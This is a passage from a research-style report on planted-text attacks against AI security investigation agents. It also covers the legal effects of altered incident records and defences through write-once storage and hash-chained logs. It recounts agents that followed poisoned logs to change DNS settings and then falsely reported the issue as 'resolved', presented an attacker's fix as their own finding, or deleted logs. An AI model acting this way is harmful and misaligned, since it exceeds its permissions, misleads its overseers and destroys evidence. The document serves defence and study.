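At DEF CON 34, the Israeli security start-up Tenet went further and showed an agent making real changes. SecurityWeek's *'Ghostjacking' Attack Uses Poisoned Logs to Turn AI Agents Bad* describes an attack that starts with a web request that Cloudflare's firewall correctly blocks. The firewall logs the request word for word, including the planted text. When someone asks an agent to review the blocked request, the agent changes the company's DNS settings to point to the attacker. These settings tell browsers and mail servers where to find a domain. The agent then reports the issue as resolved.

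SC Media's *'GhostJacking' attack turns error logs into indirect prompt injections* reports that the agent in the demonstration could read the logs through one MCP connection and change settings through another. Each permission has an ordinary use, but an agent that holds both becomes a confused deputy. The attack worked nine times out of ten against the coding agent Claude Code running Sonnet 4.6. In Shah's tests, the same model never ran a planted command.

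News reports differ on how many companies are at risk. The better figure is the researchers' count of 48 organisations with a potentially vulnerable Cloudflare set-up, six of them confirmed Fortune 500 companies. Infosecurity Magazine's *"Ghostjacking" Exploits AI Agents' Trusted Access to Evade Firewall Controls* (2026) puts it at half of the Fortune 500, which seems to reflect how many of them use the affected products.

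For an incident record, the false report of success may matter as much as the DNS change, since the next shift would read "resolved". In Tenet's demonstration with the error-tracking service Sentry, Sentry's built-in agent read a planted error report and presented the attacker's proposed fix as its own finding. A separate coding agent trusted that finding and ran the attacker's code. A security team could create the same problem by having one agent read the raw evidence and another write up the case. Neither the second agent nor a reviewer who checked only what that agent had read would see the planted text.

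*Careful Adoption of Agentic Artificial Intelligence (AI) Services*, a government guide that the US cybersecurity agency CISA (2026) announced on 1 May 2026, includes a scenario in which an agent deletes security logs. The Australian Signals Directorate wrote the guide with CISA, the US National Security Agency and the national cyber agencies of Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. In the scenario, an organisation gives an agent broad write access so that it can install software updates. Someone asks the agent to apply a security patch and also to "clean up the firewall logs", and it applies the patch and deletes the logs.

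In this invented example, a malicious insider asks the agent directly to delete logs. The agent can destroy evidence without exceeding its permissions because it never checks whether the insider has the right to delete them. The example doesn't show whether planted text can produce the same result. The agencies advise keeping agents in environments where they have no write access to logs, and holding any request to delete logs or audit records until a person approves it.

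Advice on when agents need human approval usually covers deletion and other drastic actions but not everyday edits to a case. *Rethinking Penetration Testing for AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) describes a typical security assistant that needs human approval for destructive actions but can, without approval, draft analysts' notes, suppress duplicate incidents and recommend closing a case. In *The firewall blocked the attack*, a commentary on Tenet's demonstration, Churchill (2026) proposes that agents never approve their own changes to DNS, privileges or live systems, but lists drafting an incident timeline among the tasks they can safely do alone. Although that is reasonable if the main concern is an outage, it leaves the timeline open to planted text unless someone checks the draft against the evidence.

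### Whether the record keeps the earlier state

None of these experiments tested whether the system keeps the old value when an agent changes an entry, so a team has to check this in its own system. The answer may vary by field. For example, a case system could keep every version of a comment but only the latest description or priority.

A simple check is to edit a practice case through the agent's account, then have someone else try to recover the old value, the name of the account that changed it and the time of the change. That person should look where a later investigator would, because a version history that only the vendor can retrieve is of little use to an analyst on the night shift. They should also check whether the agent's account can erase that history.

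The agent activity log may help if the case system keeps no history. A logged request to move jlee's first sign-in to 5 March shows that the agent made the change. But the request may contain only the new time. In that case, the log will include the original time, 09:02 on 3 March, only if the agent read the entry before changing it or the tool returned the old value with its result.

In the invented case, a complete edit history would let the team undo the moved sign-in, the deletion and the rewritten note. It would not reveal the false "vendor update" label or the missing custody entry, because neither overwrites anything.

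### No published test on a case record

These studies measure false conclusions, commands and changes to infrastructure. None appears to have given an agent write access to a case system, planted text in the evidence and counted the resulting changes to timelines, labels, notes or custody entries.

Breitinger and colleagues came closest to demonstrating this kind of tampering. Using only text planted on a seized device, they changed an agent's reported conclusion, made it write content of the attacker's choice to the analyst's workstation, and made it open network connections that could alert a suspect. They describe these attacks as viable under specific circumstances. The file the agent wrote did not edit the case. But if an agent keeps its notes and timeline as ordinary files on the same workstation, and its account can write to them, changing them would require much the same ability to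 make the agent write files.

These studies also do not describe a real break-in in which planted text led an agent to alter the case. Attackers have at least tried to deceive AI analysis. Nakajima's slides cite a malware sample, described by the security company Check Point in 2025, that contained instructions for any AI tool examining it to report no malware. The lack of a known case is weak evidence that none has occurred, because organisations seldom publish their case records and a successful edit would go unnoticed.

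Existing results extend fairly directly to case edits. An agent changes a case label the same way it changes a DNS setting, by outputting a request that names a tool and supplies some values, and nothing in that process makes the case system harder to attack.

Still, results from one kind of tool may not carry over to another. Tenet's planted text was written to look like a security finding that needed a fix, and making fixes was part of the agent's job. Deleting evidence is not normally part of an investigation, so a model may be more likely to refuse. But closing false alarms, merging duplicates and correcting labels are routine tasks. Planted text that presents an edit as one of these will probably work more often than an order to destroy evidence, and the edit will also be harder for a reviewer to spot.

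An experiment could settle the question with little new technology. Researchers would fill a case system with known entries, give an agent the permissions a real team would grant, and have it investigate the same evidence with and without planted text. They would compare the records before and after, and ask a second investigator to reconstruct the original entries. The runs without planted text are essential because agents also make mistakes when nobody is attacking them.

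### Resistance in newer models

Some evidence supports the objection that this problem will fade as newer models learn to ignore planted text. Pandey and Bhujang's simulated analyst, built from earlier published results, predicted that a blunt order to ignore previous instructions would succeed 92% of the time in the labelling task without defences, but the actual rate was zero. In Shah's tests, the two Claude models ran planted commands less often than any of the others. Breitinger and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Thornton in which comments claiming that someone had already audited the code did not significantly change the verdicts of eight code-review models.

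The most recent failure rates come from a November 2026 paper by Dai and Guerra-Manzanares. They gave four models 64 cases with planted text for each of several tasks, including rating an alert's severity, summarising an incident and extracting indicators such as suspicious addresses. The table shows how often each model failed without defences.

| Model | Wrong severity | Wrong severity only with planted text | Failed summary | Failed extraction |
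|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 53% | 22% | 23% | 2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 34% | 19% | 11% | 39% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 56% | 25% | 9% | 8% |
| Qwen3-32B | 27% | 25% | 8% | 2% |

Dai and Guerra-Manzanares count every wrong answer as a successful attack, including mistakes the model would have made without the attack. The second column is more informative because it covers only cases a model got right on clean evidence and wrong after someone planted text. By that measure, the attack succeeded on between 19% and 25% of severity ratings.

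In Dai and Guerra-Manzanares's study, models handled summaries better than severity ratings, the reverse of what Pandey and Bhujang found. This may be partly because Pandey and Bhujang counted a summary as a failure if it played down the attack, whereas Dai and Guerra-Manzanares checked whether it covered a list of required points. It would be unwise to assume that either task is safe.

With StateFence, the share of ratings that were wrong only because of the planted text fell to between 2% and 6%. Some of that improvement comes from handwritten rules that may not suit other incidents. One rule, for example, forces the rating to "critical" whenever the evidence shows abuse of a privileged account. On a separate set of public security logs, GPT-5.4 with StateFence still failed in 8.6% of cases.

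GPT-5.4 is the newest model in these experiments, and there appear to be no comparable rates for the strongest models of late 2026. Those models may well do better, but security teams do not always use the strongest model. Nakajima preferred open-weight models, which an organisation can run on its own computers, because evidence is often confidential and some investigations take place on isolated networks.

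A low rate in a fixed test may also be a poor guide to how an agent would handle a determined attacker. Sonnet 4.6 ran none of Shah's planted commands but followed Tenet's planted text nine times out of ten. The agents had different tools and tasks, which may account for some of the gap, but Shah used a fixed set of texts, while Tenet could refine its own. SecurityWeek reports that in another of Tenet's lab tests, one AI agent wrote attacks against another. Each refusal by the target revealed wording it would accept, until the attack worked.

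An intruder can also try many times. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p* and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>

At the 8.4% success rate that remained after Karanjai and colleagues combined their defences, an intruder who made ten attempts would have a 58% chance of succeeding at least once. At a 1% rate, the chance would be about 10% after ten attempts and 63% after a hundred. These figures assume that attempts are fully independent. They are too high for an intruder who repeats the same text, because a model that ignores a text once will often ignore it again, but they are more realistic for one who varies the wording and the hiding place.

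## What an altered record costs an investigation

An altered entry does harm when someone acts on it. In the invented case, the first sign-in happens 71 hours 28 minutes before the alert. After the agent changes the recorded time of the sign-in to 02:00 on 5 March, the interval appears to be 30 hours 30 minutes. The team uses the start time to decide which logs to search and which backups to trust, so it may never examine almost 41 hours of the intruder's activity. According to the SANS Institute, some intruders now need only eight minutes to go from first access to full administrative control of a Windows network.

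### Restoring the intruder's foothold

Suppose the team has two backups of WS-14, taken at midnight at the start of 3 March and 4 March. Responders usually prefer the latest backup that predates the break-in, because going further back loses more work. In the true timeline, the intruder created the scheduled task at 09:40 on 3 March, which rules out the 4 March backup. In the altered timeline, the break-in begins 26 hours after the 4 March backup, so that backup looks clean. Restoring it puts the task back on WS-14. If the task runs a program that gives the intruder remote access, resetting jlee's password will not keep them out.

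A careful responder might notice that the timeline still lists the task on 3 March, before the backup, but the false "vendor update" label removes that reason for doubt. If the team uses case labels to tune its alerts, marking the task harmless on WS-14 may also silence the alert for the same task on other machines.

When the intruder returns, the team may misread the second break-in as well. The team believes it restored a clean machine, so it may look for a new intruder or an unknown flaw in its software.

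### A theft that nobody assesses

Deleting the FS-2 sign-in can narrow the scope of the investigation, the list of machines and accounts that the team examines. The timeline still shows 12 GB leaving FS-2, but no entry connects the transfer to jlee's account. A large transfer at 02:10 looks much like an overnight backup. If the team accepts that explanation, FS-2 drops out of scope, and nobody checks which folders the intruder opened or whose data the intruder took. FS-2's own logs may then expire before anyone has a reason to read them.

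One alteration can undermine another. Moving the first sign-in to 02:00 places it ten minutes before the transfer, which would draw attention to FS-2 even without the deleted entry. An intruder who wanted to hide the theft would do better to delete the FS-2 sign-in and leave the first sign-in unchanged.

The rewritten note no longer links the two sign-ins and the task, so a manager may assign them to three people, each of whom finds a harmless explanation.

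### How later agents and shifts inherit the error

The next shift usually learns about a case from its timeline and summary, since nobody has time to reread every log. A second agent may receive the same summary as background for its task. By then, the false time is an ordinary entry in a trusted system, and a filter for planted instructions won't catch it because it contains no instructions.

The second agent can then appear to confirm the mistake. If an analyst asks it to find unusual activity since the break-in began, it will search the logs only from 02:00 on 5 March and so report nothing earlier. The analyst may then see two agents and a written timeline in agreement, although all three depend on one edit.

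People also copy the error from the case system into briefings for managers, insurance claims and letters to customers. Correcting the timeline does not correct these copies, and the team may not know how many exist.

A false edit is hard to notice even when the system correctly records that the agent made it. An analyst who changed a sign-in time at three in the morning would stand out, but an agent makes routine edits at all hours. If an agent makes 400 edits in a week, five of them false, and a supervisor checks 20 at random against the evidence, there is about a 23% chance that the sample includes a false one. A supervisor who reads the edits without opening the evidence will probably catch fewer, since 5 March is as plausible a date as 3 March.

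### Chain of custody

Chain of custody is the legal term for the documented history of a piece of evidence from its collection to its use in court. The custody log is meant to provide that history.

ISO/IEC 27037, a 2012 international standard on handling digital evidence, sets out a minimum custody record that includes a unique identifier for the item, who accessed it, when and where, and who took it out of storage and why. If someone unavoidably changed the item, the record must also name that person and justify the change. NIST's forensic guide, Special Publication 800-86 (2006), recommends logging every person who had physical custody of the evidence, what they did with it and when. It also recommends working on copies and verifying the integrity of both the copy and the original.

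Neither document is law, and both predate investigation agents. NIST's wording suits a laptop in a locked cupboard better than a memory image that a program copies across a network. On a literal reading, the agent could copy WS-14's memory without any person having custody of it. A team that uses agents should therefore treat the agent as a handler of evidence and name a person who is responsible for its actions.

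The missing custody entry is more serious for a memory image than for a disk image. An examiner who doubts a disk image can often copy the disk again. A computer's memory changes constantly and loses its contents when the machine shuts down, so the team can't replace the image it has.

### Excluded evidence and evidence with little weight

A missing custody entry rarely keeps evidence out of a US court. The judge decides whether evidence is admissible, meaning whether the jury may consider it, and the jury decides how much weight to give it. In *Melendez-Diaz v. Massachusetts* (2009), the Supreme Court noted that gaps in the chain of custody normally affect the weight of evidence rather than its admissibility. The memory image would probably be admissible, but the opposing lawyer could point to the missing entry, and the jury might disregard the image as a result.

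The standard for admission is low. Under Rule 901(a) of the U.S. Courts' *Federal Rules of Evidence*, a party needs only enough evidence to support a finding that an item is what the party claims it is. Rule 902 goes further and allows a signed certificate to replace a witness for some kinds of record:

- **Rule 902(13)** covers a record generated by an electronic system that produces accurate results, such as FS-2's sign-in log.
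- **Rule 902(14)** covers data copied from a device or file and authenticated by "a process of digital identification". In practice this usually means that the hash of the copy matches the hash of the original.

In both cases, a qualified person must sign the certificate, and the other side must receive notice and a fair chance to challenge it. Rule 902(14) suits a disk image better than a memory image, because nobody can go back and hash the memory as it was when it was copied. For WS-14, the team would more likely need a witness, or a certificate under Rule 902(13) that describes how the collection tool works.

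Certifying a record does not show that its content is true. According to a draft committee note in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (Furman, 2026), Rule 902(13) covers authenticity but does not assure reliability. The administrator of the case system could honestly certify that a printout shows exactly what the system held, and the printout would be authentic even though the first sign-in time it lists, 02:00 on 5 March, is false.

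A court is more likely to exclude the team's timeline if the source logs are gone. Rule 1006 admits a summary of records that are too long to examine conveniently in court, but the party offering it must make the underlying records available to the other side, which is impossible once the logs have expired. The team could instead rely on Rule 1004, which allows other evidence of a lost original's content unless the party offering it lost or destroyed the original in bad faith. An organisation whose agent followed an intruder's instruction would have a good argument that it had not acted in bad faith.

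Case notes face a further obstacle because they are hearsay: statements made outside court that a party offers as true. Organisations usually rely on an exception for routine business records. That exception fails if the opponent shows that the source of the information or the method of preparation makes the record untrustworthy. If the agent rewrote a note under the analyst's name and the analyst testified to not having written it, the judge could exclude the note, and the opponent's lawyers would have reason to question every other note in the case.

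### Conclusions produced by an agent

The rules are less settled when the evidence is an agent's own conclusion. An expert witness who relies on an AI tool must satisfy Rule 702, which requires reliable methods, reliably applied to the facts. A technician who only typed the question and printed the answer isn't testifying as an expert. As a result, according to law professor Jeffrey Bellin, no rule squarely prevents a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT identified the defendant as the perpetrator (abstract reproduced in Solum, 2026, *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem*).

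Proposed Rule 707 would fill that gap, but it is not in force. The federal Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules published a first version for comment in August 2025. That version applied the tests in Rule 702 to "machine-generated" evidence offered without an expert. Most commenters thought the term was too broad, and they disagreed about whether such evidence should ever be admissible without an expert to explain it.

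On 7 May 2026 the committee decided not to advance the rule. Furman sets out a revised draft that covers only artificial intelligence and ordinarily requires an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the evidence. In exceptional circumstances a court could accept other proof, such as convincing validation tests. The committee wanted technical experts to examine the draft in the autumn, and the draft would need another round of public comment. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated that any version was more than three years from taking effect, and Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as moving slowly towards shelving the project.

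Even if the rule never takes effect, the draft note is a useful guide to the questions a judge may ask about a system: what records it keeps, what it deletes, and whether anyone can reproduce or audit its output. An agent that overwrites old values in the case record would do badly on all of these questions.

The committee is also holding a draft Rule 901(c) in reserve for deepfakes. Under it, a party that alleges fabrication by generative AI must first produce evidence of it. The party offering the item must then show that it is more likely authentic than not, which is a higher standard than usual. The draft's definition of generative AI includes systems that create text, so it might cover a case note that an agent rewrote. To trigger the rule, the opponent would need something specific, such as planted text in the evidence and a matching edit, rather than a general argument that intruders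 can manipulate agents.

The SANS Institute describes Protocol SIFT as inadmissible in court and has not validated it for criminal or civil proceedings. Any courtroom use would first require formal validation, a review of the documentation and peer scrutiny. This is the developer's warning, not a court ruling, and judges rule on individual items of evidence rather than on products. An examiner who reran the same forensic tools by hand could probably testify about the results, but an organisation that offered the agent's own report would have to explain why it had ignored the warning.

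### Whether the organisation took reasonable steps

If the agent has deleted evidence, a court may also have to decide whether to penalise the organisation for the loss. In US federal civil cases, Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure governs lost electronic information. As *Amended Rule 37(e)* (2017) explains, the rule applies only if all of the following are true:

1. The party should have preserved the information because it was involved in litigation or could reasonably foresee it.
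2. The party lost the information because it failed to take reasonable steps to preserve it.
3. Further discovery (the exchange of evidence before trial) can't restore or replace it.

If the loss harms the other side, the court may order measures no greater than necessary to cure that harm. The court may presume that the lost information was unfavourable to the party that lost it, tell the jury to presume so, or decide the case against that party, but only if the party intended to deprive its opponent of the information.

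Suppose customers sue over the theft of their files from FS-2, and the agent has deleted the team's export of FS-2's log. If a central log server still holds the same events, the team can replace the export and the rule does not apply. If no other copy exists, the two sides will argue about whether the team took reasonable steps to preserve the log.

The organisation can argue that the rule does not demand perfection. In *Marten Transport v. Plattform Advertising*, a company lost a computer's browsing history in a routine replacement of the machine. The court did not find a failure to take reasonable steps, and warned against judging the decision with hindsight. The advisory committee's note to the 2015 rule also recognises that some losses are outside a party's control, such as those caused by a malicious software attack on a storage system. An organisation that bought a reputable product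 and followed the vendor's advice could argue that an intruder who steers its agent is a similar outside cause.

The customers can reply that the same note also says courts may need to consider how much the party knew about such risks and did to protect against them. By late 2026, the organisation would find it difficult to claim ignorance. StrangeBee warns its own customers that its safeguards don't eliminate manipulation, and the government guide that CISA announced in May advises against giving agents write access to logs. The organisation chose to let the agent delete evidence, and a second copy of a log export costs very little. The customers could also cite *O'Berry v. Turner*, in which the court was not satisfied with a party's minimal effort to preserve the only paper copy of some electronic data.

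The customers have the better argument if the agent could delete the only copy of evidence that the organisation expected to need in court. The organisation's position is much stronger if it kept another copy out of the agent's reach and lost that copy for an unrelated reason. No published ruling appears to address an investigation agent that deleted evidence, so both arguments rely on older cases in which evidence was lost in other ways.

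The harshest penalties seem unlikely in either case. *Amended Rule 37(e)* notes that courts attribute the intent of a company's employees and agents to the company, but "agents" here means people acting on its behalf. The intruder meant to destroy the evidence but was not acting for the company. It would be different if an employee learned of the planted text and let the investigation agent continue in order to get rid of an awkward log.

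Milder measures can still harm a party's case. In *Ericksen v. Kaplan Higher Education*, the court barred the use of an email because of a failure to preserve data that might have disproved its authenticity. An organisation could likewise lose the use of its timeline if it failed to preserve the logs needed to check it.

### Breach notices

An organisation may have to report a break-in to regulators within days, long before any lawsuit. Article 33 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, covers breaches of personal data. Article 23 of NIS2, an EU cybersecurity directive, covers significant incidents at organisations in sectors such as energy, transport and health. In the United States, Item 1.05 of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) Form 8-K requires listed companies to disclose material incidents, meaning those a reasonable investor would consider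 important.

| Rule | What starts the clock | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 33 | The organisation becomes aware of a personal data breach | 72 hours, where feasible |
| NIS2, Article 23 | The organisation becomes aware of a significant incident | Early warning within 24 hours and a notification within 72 hours; final report within one month of the notification |
| SEC, Form 8-K, Item 1.05 | The company determines that the incident is material | Four business days |

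A false time for the first sign-in affects what the organisation reports. An SEC filing must describe the material aspects of the incident's nature, scope and timing, and a final NIS2 report must cover its likely root cause. The false time does not by itself change a deadline, because none of these reporting deadlines is counted from the break-in. If the team recognises a significant incident when the alert arrives at 08:30 on 6 March, it must send the NIS2 early warning by 08:30 on 7 March, whichever sign-in time is in the record.

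Deleting the FS-2 sign-in is more likely to cause a missed deadline, because the team may not realise it has a breach to report. European data protection authorities consider an organisation aware once it is reasonably certain that an incident has compromised personal data. If the team discovers the theft on 20 March, it can argue that its 72 hours began that day. A regulator could reply that the 12 GB transfer was in the timeline from the start and that a prompt investigation would have explained it. Article 33 also requires the organisation to document every personal data breach so the regulator can check its compliance. The organisation would probably have to rely on the altered record to show when it became aware of the breach.

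The SEC's rule leaves more to the company's judgement, since the deadline runs from the company's own decision that the incident is material. It must make that decision without unreasonable delay after discovering the incident. A company that believes an intruder briefly used one account and took nothing may reasonably decide that the incident is not material. Once it learns about FS-2, it has to reconsider and may have to explain both the theft and the delay to investors.

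Regulators expect early notices to be incomplete. Hickman, a lawyer quoted by White & Case (2026), says first reports under the GDPR are necessarily very high-level, and a more detailed investigation and report follow. An organisation can therefore correct a wrong start time in its first notice fairly easily. The same error is more damaging in a final report, which regulators will treat as the result of a completed investigation.

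The European Commission's proposed Digital Omnibus would change these rules. It would extend the GDPR deadline to 96 hours and limit notices to higher-risk breaches, according to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the digital legislative framework*. The proposal is not yet law, and Bright Defense's *EU Digital Omnibus Seeks 96-Hour GDPR Breach Deadline* lists it as awaiting a committee decision in Parliament, with the latest amendments dated 27 July 2026. The extra day would give a team slightly more time to check its timeline against the logs. The higher threshold could make a deleted entry more harmful, because an organisation that had wrongly left FS-2 out of scope could more easily conclude that it had no duty to notify anyone.

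## Append-only evidence stores and what they prove

A team can protect the incident record against later changes by putting entries in storage that refuses to alter or delete them, or by linking the entries cryptographically so that a later check will reveal any change. Such storage preserves the evidence. Linking makes the record tamper-evident, so the team can detect that an entry was changed but can't recover the original. Schneier and Kelsey point out in *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines* that no cryptographic method can prevent deletion. Preventing it takes something physical, such as a write-once disc or a paper printout.

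### Storage that refuses changes

Cloud providers now offer write-once storage as a software setting, usually under the name "object lock". AWS's *Locking objects with Object Lock* describes the version from Amazon Web Services. An object is a stored file, and the service keeps each version of it. A lock protects one version for a set period, in one of two modes:

- **Governance mode** stops most users from deleting the version, but an administrator with a special permission can override the lock. The request must explicitly ask for the override. AWS's web console includes that request by default, so an administrator who has the permission can delete locked evidence there as easily as any other file.
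- **Compliance mode** has no override. Nobody can delete the version or shorten its lock, not even the root user, who otherwise controls the whole account. The only way to remove the file early is to delete the AWS account.

Compliance mode is the better choice for evidence that the team can't collect again, such as the memory image of WS-14, because in governance mode an agent that runs under an administrator's login may inherit the power to override the lock. But mistakes can't be undone in compliance mode either, so a team that accidentally locks a huge disk image for ten years has to keep it that long. AWS suggests testing the settings in governance mode first.

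Both modes protect a file only until its retention period ends. If the team stores an export of FS-2's log on 6 March with a 30-day lock, anyone with ordinary delete permission can remove it from 5 April onward. Users can extend the lock before then, but they have to remember to. AWS offers two alternatives for cases with no known end date. A legal hold lasts until a user with the relevant permission removes it, which can happen at any time. An event hold lasts until someone releases it, and the file then stays locked for a further fixed period. If that period is one year, the team would still have a year to notice that a manipulated agent had released the hold early.

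A lock protects a version of a file but not the file's name. If an agent uploads a false timeline under the same name, AWS accepts it as a new version, and anyone who opens the file without specifying a version sees the false one. An ordinary delete request also appears to succeed, because AWS adds a "delete marker" that hides the file while keeping the locked version. An investigator who doesn't list all versions could conclude that the evidence is gone.

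Locks also suit finished files better than a timeline that analysts edit all day. The team can store each edit as a separate locked object. It can also lock a copy of the whole case at intervals, but the copies will miss any value that someone entered and then changed between them.

Write-once storage preserves evidence well but is weaker at proving to an outsider that the evidence is unchanged. AWS had Cohasset Associates assess Object Lock, its write-once feature, for use under US financial record-keeping rules, and that assessment is useful support. But an opposing expert can't tell from the file alone that it was locked the whole time, and has to trust the provider and the team's settings.

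### How a hash chain reveals a change

The second method gives the expert something to check. It uses a cryptographic hash function, *H*, which turns data of any length into a short string of fixed length. SHA-256, a common choice today, produces 32 bytes. *How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document* (Haber and Stornetta, 1991) requires that such a function be easy to compute and that nobody be able, in practice, to find two different inputs that give the same output.

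A separate hash for each entry would reveal an edit, but someone could still delete an entry together with its hash. A hash chain prevents this by including the previous hash in each new one:

*h(i)* = *H*(*h(i−1)* ‖ *e(i)*)

*e(i)* is the entry at position *i*, *h(i)* is its hash, and ‖ means joining two pieces of data end to end. The chain starts from a fixed value, *h(0)*, such as a row of zeros. The table shows a chain of three entries from the invented case. The hashes are also invented, and only four characters long to keep them readable.

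| Position | Entry | Previous hash | Stored hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 March, 09:02: jlee signs in from an unfamiliar address | 0000 | 7c1e |
| 2 | 3 March, 09:40: a scheduled task appears on WS-14 | 7c1e | b05a |
| 3 | 3 March, 11:15: jlee signs in to FS-2 | b05a | 41d9 |

If someone changes the date in the second entry to 5 March, hashing 7c1e with the new text gives, say, e933, which doesn't match the stored b05a. The editor can hide this by replacing b05a with e933. But the check on the third entry now hashes e933 with that entry's text and gets 9f27 instead of 41d9, so the third entry fails even though nobody changed it. To hide the edit completely, the editor has to recompute every hash from the second entry to the end of the log.

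The calculation uses no secret, so anyone who can rewrite the whole file can rebuild the chain in moments, and the new chain will pass every check. Removing entries from the end is even easier, because the first two rows of the table are a valid chain without the third.

Vela and Pellicer describe four levels of protection for a custody log: a plain list of who accessed what, a hash chain, a chain with digital signatures, and a ledger spread across several organisations. They knowingly stopped at the second level in their own system, where an administrator can still alter the list of hashes, because they wanted to show that the whole forensic pipeline could work before strengthening any one part. Signatures would make a forged chain harder to produce, but not for someone who controls the signing key. Shared ledgers remove the single custodian, though Vela and Pellicer note that many such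 proposals never get past a laboratory prototype.

Haber and Stornetta faced the same problem in designing a service to certify when a document existed. The certificates had to be trustworthy even if the service was dishonest. Their model was a laboratory notebook with numbered, sewn-in pages. Each certificate includes details of the previous client's request, and the service also tells each client who came next. Anyone who doubts a certificate can ask the neighbouring clients for theirs. The service can't insert a document into last week's sequence, because last week's clients already hold certificates that don't mention it. The only remaining way to cheat is to invent a chain of clients long enough to outlast the most persistent doubter. The scheme is secure because other people hold pieces of the chain, and a log kept inside one company has no such holders.

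### Checkpoints outside the operator's reach

A checkpoint supplies that outside copy. It is a signed digest of the log at one moment, kept where the log's operator cannot change it. For a hash chain, it needs to contain only the latest hash, the number of entries and the time. The latest hash depends on every earlier entry, so its 32 bytes are enough to expose a change to any of them. The number of entries shows whether someone has later cut the log short.

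Bayer, Haber and Stornetta (1992), in *Improving the Efficiency and Reliability of Digital Time-Stamping*, suggested publishing such values in newspaper advertisements, because libraries in many places keep newspapers on microfilm. A security team could send its checkpoints to an outside law firm, an insurer or a timestamping service.

Only entries written since the last checkpoint can be changed unnoticed. Suppose the team makes checkpoints at 14:00 and 14:10, and an analyst writes a note at 14:03. If someone rewrites the note and rebuilds the chain at 14:08, the 14:10 checkpoint will cover the false version and nobody will be able to tell. The same change made at 14:12 would be detectable, because the rebuilt chain wouldn't match the 14:10 checkpoint.

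Ten minutes between checkpoints is a long time for an agent. Protocol SIFT's demonstration analysed a whole drive in under 15 minutes, so only one or two checkpoints would have fallen within it. Checkpoints are small enough to make more often, even after every entry. At one every ten minutes, a day's hashes take up less than 5 kilobytes.

Someone still has to compare the log with the checkpoints. When a comparison fails, the team can look for the last checkpoint that matches. The first altered or missing entry comes after that point. The checkpoints don't show the entry's original content, and the team needs another copy to recover it, so it makes sense to keep the log itself in write-once storage and the checkpoints somewhere else.

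### Trusted timestamps

If the team's own computer supplies the time in a checkpoint, an opponent can argue that the team set the clock back. A trusted timestamp comes from an outside authority. RFC 3161, an internet specification from 2001, sets out the usual procedure. The team sends the hash of a document, and the authority adds the current time, signs the result and returns it. The authority receives only the hash, so the evidence stays confidential. Haber and Stornetta described this arrangement in 1991.

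A timestamp shows that a document existed by a certain time, but not when someone wrote it or when the events in it took place. If the team gets a timestamp for its timeline on 6 March and an agent later moves jlee's first sign-in to 5 March, the team can prove that the timeline gave 3 March before the change. The team still needs the source log to show that 3 March is right.

A signature does not stop a dishonest authority from certifying the wrong time, so a team with a lot at stake could use two unrelated authorities.

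Old timestamps can lose their value in a case that lasts for years, because a signing key may leak or researchers may find a flaw in the hash function. Bayer and colleagues showed how to renew a timestamp before that happens, by using a stronger method to stamp the document and its old certificate together. This corrected Haber and Stornetta's earlier suggestion to restamp the certificate alone, because if the old hash function fails, someone could produce a different document that matches the same certificate.

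### Short proofs from a long log

A hash chain is awkward when the team wants to prove one thing to an outsider. To show a regulator that a single entry belongs to a log of a million entries, the team may have to hand over data for every later entry up to the next checkpoint. A Merkle tree makes the proof much shorter. The team hashes each entry, then hashes the results in pairs, then hashes those results in pairs, until one hash remains. This last hash is the root, and it goes into the checkpoint. With four entries:

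- *a* = *H*(*e(1)*), *b* = *H*(*e(2)*), *c* = *H*(*e(3)*), *d* = *H*(*e(4)*)
- *left* = *H*(*a* ‖ *b*), *right* = *H*(*c* ‖ *d*)
- *root* = *H*(*left* ‖ *right*)

To prove that the third entry is in the log, the team gives the regulator that entry and two hashes, *d* and *left*. The regulator hashes the entry to get *c*, joins it with *d* to get *right*, and joins *left* with *right* to get the root. If the root matches the checkpoint, the entry was in the log when the checkpoint was made. This is an **inclusion proof**. Doubling the log adds one hash to the proof, so a log of a million entries (about 2<sup>20</sup>) needs 20 hashes, or 640 bytes at 32 bytes each. The regulator doesn't see the text of any other entry, which helps when most of the case is confidential.

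A **consistency proof** shows that a newer log still contains everything in an older one, in the same order. Suppose the regulator saved the root of the four-entry log, and the log now has eight entries. The new root is the hash of the old root joined with the root of the four new entries. The team sends the regulator the root of the new entries, and the regulator hashes it with the saved root and checks that the result matches the new root. If someone has changed the second entry in the meantime, no hash that the team can find will produce the new root when combined with the saved one. Other log sizes need a few more hashes, but the proof is still about as short as an inclusion proof.

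Crosby and Wallach applied trees to tamper-evident logs in 2009. According to *VCT* (Xing, Li and colleagues, 2026), a design for verifiable records of chatbot conversations, this kept inclusion proofs from growing in proportion to the log. Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs for the certificates that browsers use to identify websites, uses the same kinds of proof on a large scale. It lets outsiders check that nobody has rewritten a log's history.

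An operator could still keep two logs and show one to the insurer and the other to the regulator. Both would receive valid proofs, and neither would notice anything wrong until they compared roots. Xing and colleagues address this by having a user's devices exchange signed roots. In an incident, everyone outside the organisation only needs to check their proofs against the same published checkpoint.

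### Keys that change after every entry

Checkpoints require a connection to somewhere safe. Schneier and Kelsey designed a method for machines that are often offline, and published the journal version as *Secure Audit Logs to Support Computer Forensics* (1999). It adds a secret key to the hash chain. The logging machine uses the key to compute an authentication code for each entry, and nobody without the key can produce a valid code. The important step comes next. As soon as the machine has written entry *i*, it replaces its key:

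*K(i+1)* = *H*(*K(i)*)

It then erases *K(i)*. Hashing works in only one direction, so an intruder who takes over the machine after entry 500 finds *K(501)* but can't work back to *K(500)* or any earlier key. The intruder can delete old entries but can't write replacements that pass the check. A trusted computer elsewhere holds the first key, can compute all the others from it, and discovers the damage the next time the two machines connect. An intruder who arrives after the machine has written an entry but before it has changed the key can still forge that last entry.

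Bellare and Yee (1997) named this property "forward integrity" and defined it formally. An intruder who obtains the current key must not be able to alter earlier entries undetected.

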